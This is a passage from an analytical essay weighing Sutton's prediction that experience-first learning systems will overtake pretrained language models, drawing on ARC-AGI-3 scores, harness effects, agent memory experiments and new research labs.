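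| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Harness with OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

Attempts stop at five times the human number of actions, so any completed level scores at least about 4 per cent. The levels Claude Opus 4.6 completed can therefore be worth no more than about an eighth of the total. GPT-6 Astra could have scored 62.7 per cent by finishing every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the human standard, or by finishing fewer levels more efficiently.

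Within six months, models first trained on human text went from almost total failure to near the level of a human beginner on games whose rules they had to discover. This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's view that such models can't learn what their actions will cause. But it doesn't support the claim that pretraining alone is enough. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, base models still did poorly in March 2026 on the first ARC test, a set of simple pattern puzzles from 2019. Progress on that test came with models that reason at length before answering.

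The models' scores may also have risen partly because the models practised on similar games. The foundation believes that models were trained, by accident or on purpose, on material like its two earlier tests. While solving a puzzle from one of those tests, a Gemini model used the tests' usual code for colours, which its instructions had not mentioned. For ARC-AGI-3, developers could generate thousands of similar games and use RL to train models on them. If they did, Silver and Sutton could attribute part of the rise to learning from experience. Readers could not tell from a score table or launch announcement whether developers had done this.

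### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that determines what the model sees at each turn, what remains available from earlier turns, and which tools the model can use. GPT-6 Astra had the same weights in both September tests, so the harness accounts for the whole 37-point difference.

Memory probably explains much of it. A single picture in these games has 4,096 cells. If each cell takes one token, fifty pictures take about 200,000 tokens, and a long game will soon exceed what a model can read at once. Something has to condense or discard the older material. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage this material. A model that loses its notes on level two may have to rediscover the rules on level five, using up extra actions.

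*ARC-AGI-3* explains why the foundation distrusts scores that depend on special harnesses. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one that researchers had developed on a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0.0 per cent with or without the harness. The harness contained a good deal of human insight into how to play, which did not carry over to the second game.

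This objection applies less to OpenAI's 99.9 per cent, because that score covers hidden games that the company could not have prepared for individually. OpenAI could still have designed the features with this kind of game in mind. The Standard score is better for comparing companies. The higher score is also informative for the dispute about experience, because it suggests that the model could work out nearly all the games once it had a good way to remember what it had tried.

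Karten's *Continual Harness* describes another harness for the same purpose, which lets a model store memories, write reusable skills and revise its own instructions as it plays. In earlier trials on two Pokémon games, the system started with no stored memories or hand-made tools and reached the early and middle stages.

### Learning without changing the weights

When GPT-6 Astra plays a new game, its weights stay the same. Whatever it learns about the game is in its context, the text and images it can read when choosing its next action. Whether this counts as learning from experience depends on the definition.

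In a footnote, Silver and Sutton define an RL algorithm as one that adapts its behaviour through trial and error, and they say the adaptation can happen "by any means", including within the context. By that definition, a language model that masters an unfamiliar game by trial and error in its context has learned from experience.

Sutton took a stricter view in his interview with Patel, saying that language models don't really predict what will happen next, because they don't change when something unexpected occurs. Patel replied that a model solving a mathematics problem will notice when an approach is failing and try another. The ARC-AGI-3 scores support Patel on this point, because no system could finish dozens of unfamiliar games in a near-human number of actions without changing its behaviour in response to what it saw.

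Sutton's stronger objection is that the lesson disappears when the session ends. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a simple remedy, according to elDiarioAR's *Una IA abandonada en una isla desierta virtual inventa sus propios juegos*. The researchers left 13 agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 on a virtual island for 30 hours each with no assigned task. The agents wrote their discoveries and failures in text files that survived restarts. Six found that a block travels much further when thrown mid-jump, which the simulation's designers had not foreseen.

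The researchers then gave these agents and fresh copies of the model the same task, carrying objects to the highest peak. The experienced agents placed 10.3 objects on average and the fresh copies 3.5. In another task, deleting the note on how to produce extra blocks cut the average number of towers from six to two, and deleting a mistaken belief about stacking improved performance. The notes therefore caused the difference. The work has not yet gone through peer review, and an agent using this method can keep only what it can put into words, which may include the trick of throwing in mid-jump but would not include a sense of balance.

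The agents adapted to the island through their own experience, but they still aren't experience-first systems, because pretraining and later training had already given them the ability to form hypotheses, keep notes and use them. AdA shows that RL can produce rapid adaptation without human text, at least inside one simulator. Whether it can do so across tasks as varied as those that language models handle is still unknown.

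### What the experience-first projects have shown

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. Kahn reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest first round of investment ever in Europe. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that it will use Nvidia's new Vera Rubin processors through Google. By September it had hired six senior people whom it calls cofounders, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. The company confirmed the hires to Kahn but declined to say more. None of these reports describes a trained system or a test result.

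Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed announced their company, Oak Lab, in July 2026. They had left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the game developer John Carmack, to take "a slightly different path", according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture*. The lab hopes to one day build an agent with a trillion weights that learns in real time without storing or replaying data and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*).

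The design behind the company is older than the company. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk Sutton gave in 2025, sets out an agent in which every part keeps learning and every weight has its own learning rate, which the agent also learns. The agent builds up abstract knowledge in five steps:

1. It constructs a feature, which is some pattern in what it perceives.
2. It sets itself the task of bringing that feature about.
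3. It learns a way of acting that does so.
4. It learns a model of what that way of acting leads to.
5. It uses the model to plan.

In a household robot, the feature might be an open door. The robot would learn how to open doors, then learn that opening this one leads to the kitchen, and could then plan a route without computing each hand movement. The blogger galtay heard the talk and called the ideas exciting but not yet fully worked out.

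Sutton's research group has published results on one part of the problem. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024) found that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn when they face a long series of tasks. Continual backpropagation, a method that keeps resetting a few little-used units in the network, prevented this. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton also claims that the ideas behind this method make catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning wipes out old, "totally curable", but this remains a claim about what the method could do.

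Lewandowski and colleagues (2025) found that the difficulty persists. In *The World Is Bigger!*, they built an artificial test of how well an agent keeps adapting by learning new predictions. Ordinary nonlinear deep networks struggled to keep adapting. Simpler linear ones did better as they grew, but they can represent far less. The results point to an obstacle to building the kind of general agent Sutton wants, but none of them comes from testing such an agent.

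IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* reports that a company called Induction Labs trained a model to simulate a computer terminal, using only experience that another model had generated by exploring. The company says its model outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark for such simulations. But the article says only that this stage of training used no human-supervised data, so the model may still have been pretrained. The figures are also the company's own, and simulating a terminal is a narrow skill.

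### Why RL after pretraining is a different case

By 2026 many leading language models had learned a great deal through RL. If they counted as experience-first systems, the prediction would already be true, but it would no longer be a useful test. Both sides expected RL on a pretrained model to work, so its success cannot show that a system does better without starting from human text.

The same applies to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which practised reasoning without imitating worked solutions but started from a pretrained model, and to AlphaProof, whose training began with human proofs. Using a high proportion of training compute for RL isn't enough either if the model could not have earned its first reward without pretraining.

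Models that combine pretraining with RL could, however, fulfil the forecast in Silver and Sutton's joint paper that experience will become the main source of improvement. In the interview with Patel, Sutton also predicts that systems using human knowledge will give way to ones that "just trained from experience and computation". Only an experience-first system could fulfil that prediction, so success for the joint forecast would not by itself confirm Sutton's.

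### A prediction without a deadline

The reports above don't show Ineffable or Oak Lab producing a general agent trained without human text. Sutton set no date by which one should appear, so his prediction could always come true later. It can still lose credibility over time, and faster if its supporters expected such an agent soon.

Suppose a believer in experience-first systems gives them an even chance of overtaking within *m* years, with the same chance each year. The believer's probability of no overtaking after *t* years is 0.5^(*t*/*m*). Suppose a sceptic gives it only a 2 per cent chance each year, so the sceptic's probability of no overtaking is 0.98^*t*. Each year without overtaking multiplies the odds in favour of the sceptic's view by 0.98/0.5^(1/*m*). The table gives this factor for three values of *m*.

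| Believer's even-chance date | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 5 years | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 20 years | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Someone who expected a rival within two years should have serious doubts after five years without one, but ten years without one barely tests a prediction of twenty. Silver and Sutton called the transition to the era of experience "imminent" in 2025, which seems to fit the first row, but they meant the broader change that pretrained models could also bring about. Sutton's stronger prediction has no published deadline, so it can't be matched to a row.

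The factor also depends on the starting date. With *m* at five years, it is less than 1.1 by December when counted from Ineffable's funding in April 2026, and about 2.9 when counted from AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

Defenders of the later date can argue that companies building language models spend far more than the experience-first companies have raised, and that a method may fail to advance for lack of money alone. If research on experience-first systems ran at a tenth of the pace that equal funding would allow, ten years without a rival would count as only one year, and the factor in the middle row would fall from 3.3 to 1.1.

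Two considerations weaken this defence. First, experience-first research was once prominent, from DeepMind's early game-playing systems to AlphaStar. Silver and Sutton say that the field then largely discarded it in favour of agents with wider abilities, so the shortage of money is partly a result of what the method had failed to deliver. Second, The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton as saying that current deep learning is "weak and inefficient" and needs "fundamentally new ideas". If ideas are the bottleneck, more processors would not have produced a rival much sooner. Missing ideas would give him another reason for the delay, but they could explain a delay of any length, since nobody can say how long an idea should take to find. This diagnosis also fits poorly with his joint paper of 2025, in which he argued that today's technology,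 with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation.

Smaller achievements should come before a complete rival to language models, so their absence would be informative much sooner. Sutton told Patel that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. An agent that learned as flexibly as a squirrel, in surroundings its designers had not simulated, would be strong evidence for his programme even if it could not read. A system trained without human text would also be strong evidence if it matched pretrained models on unfamiliar games under the same limit on actions. If several well-funded years produced neither, that would count against the prediction more than the lack of a system that can do everything a language model does.
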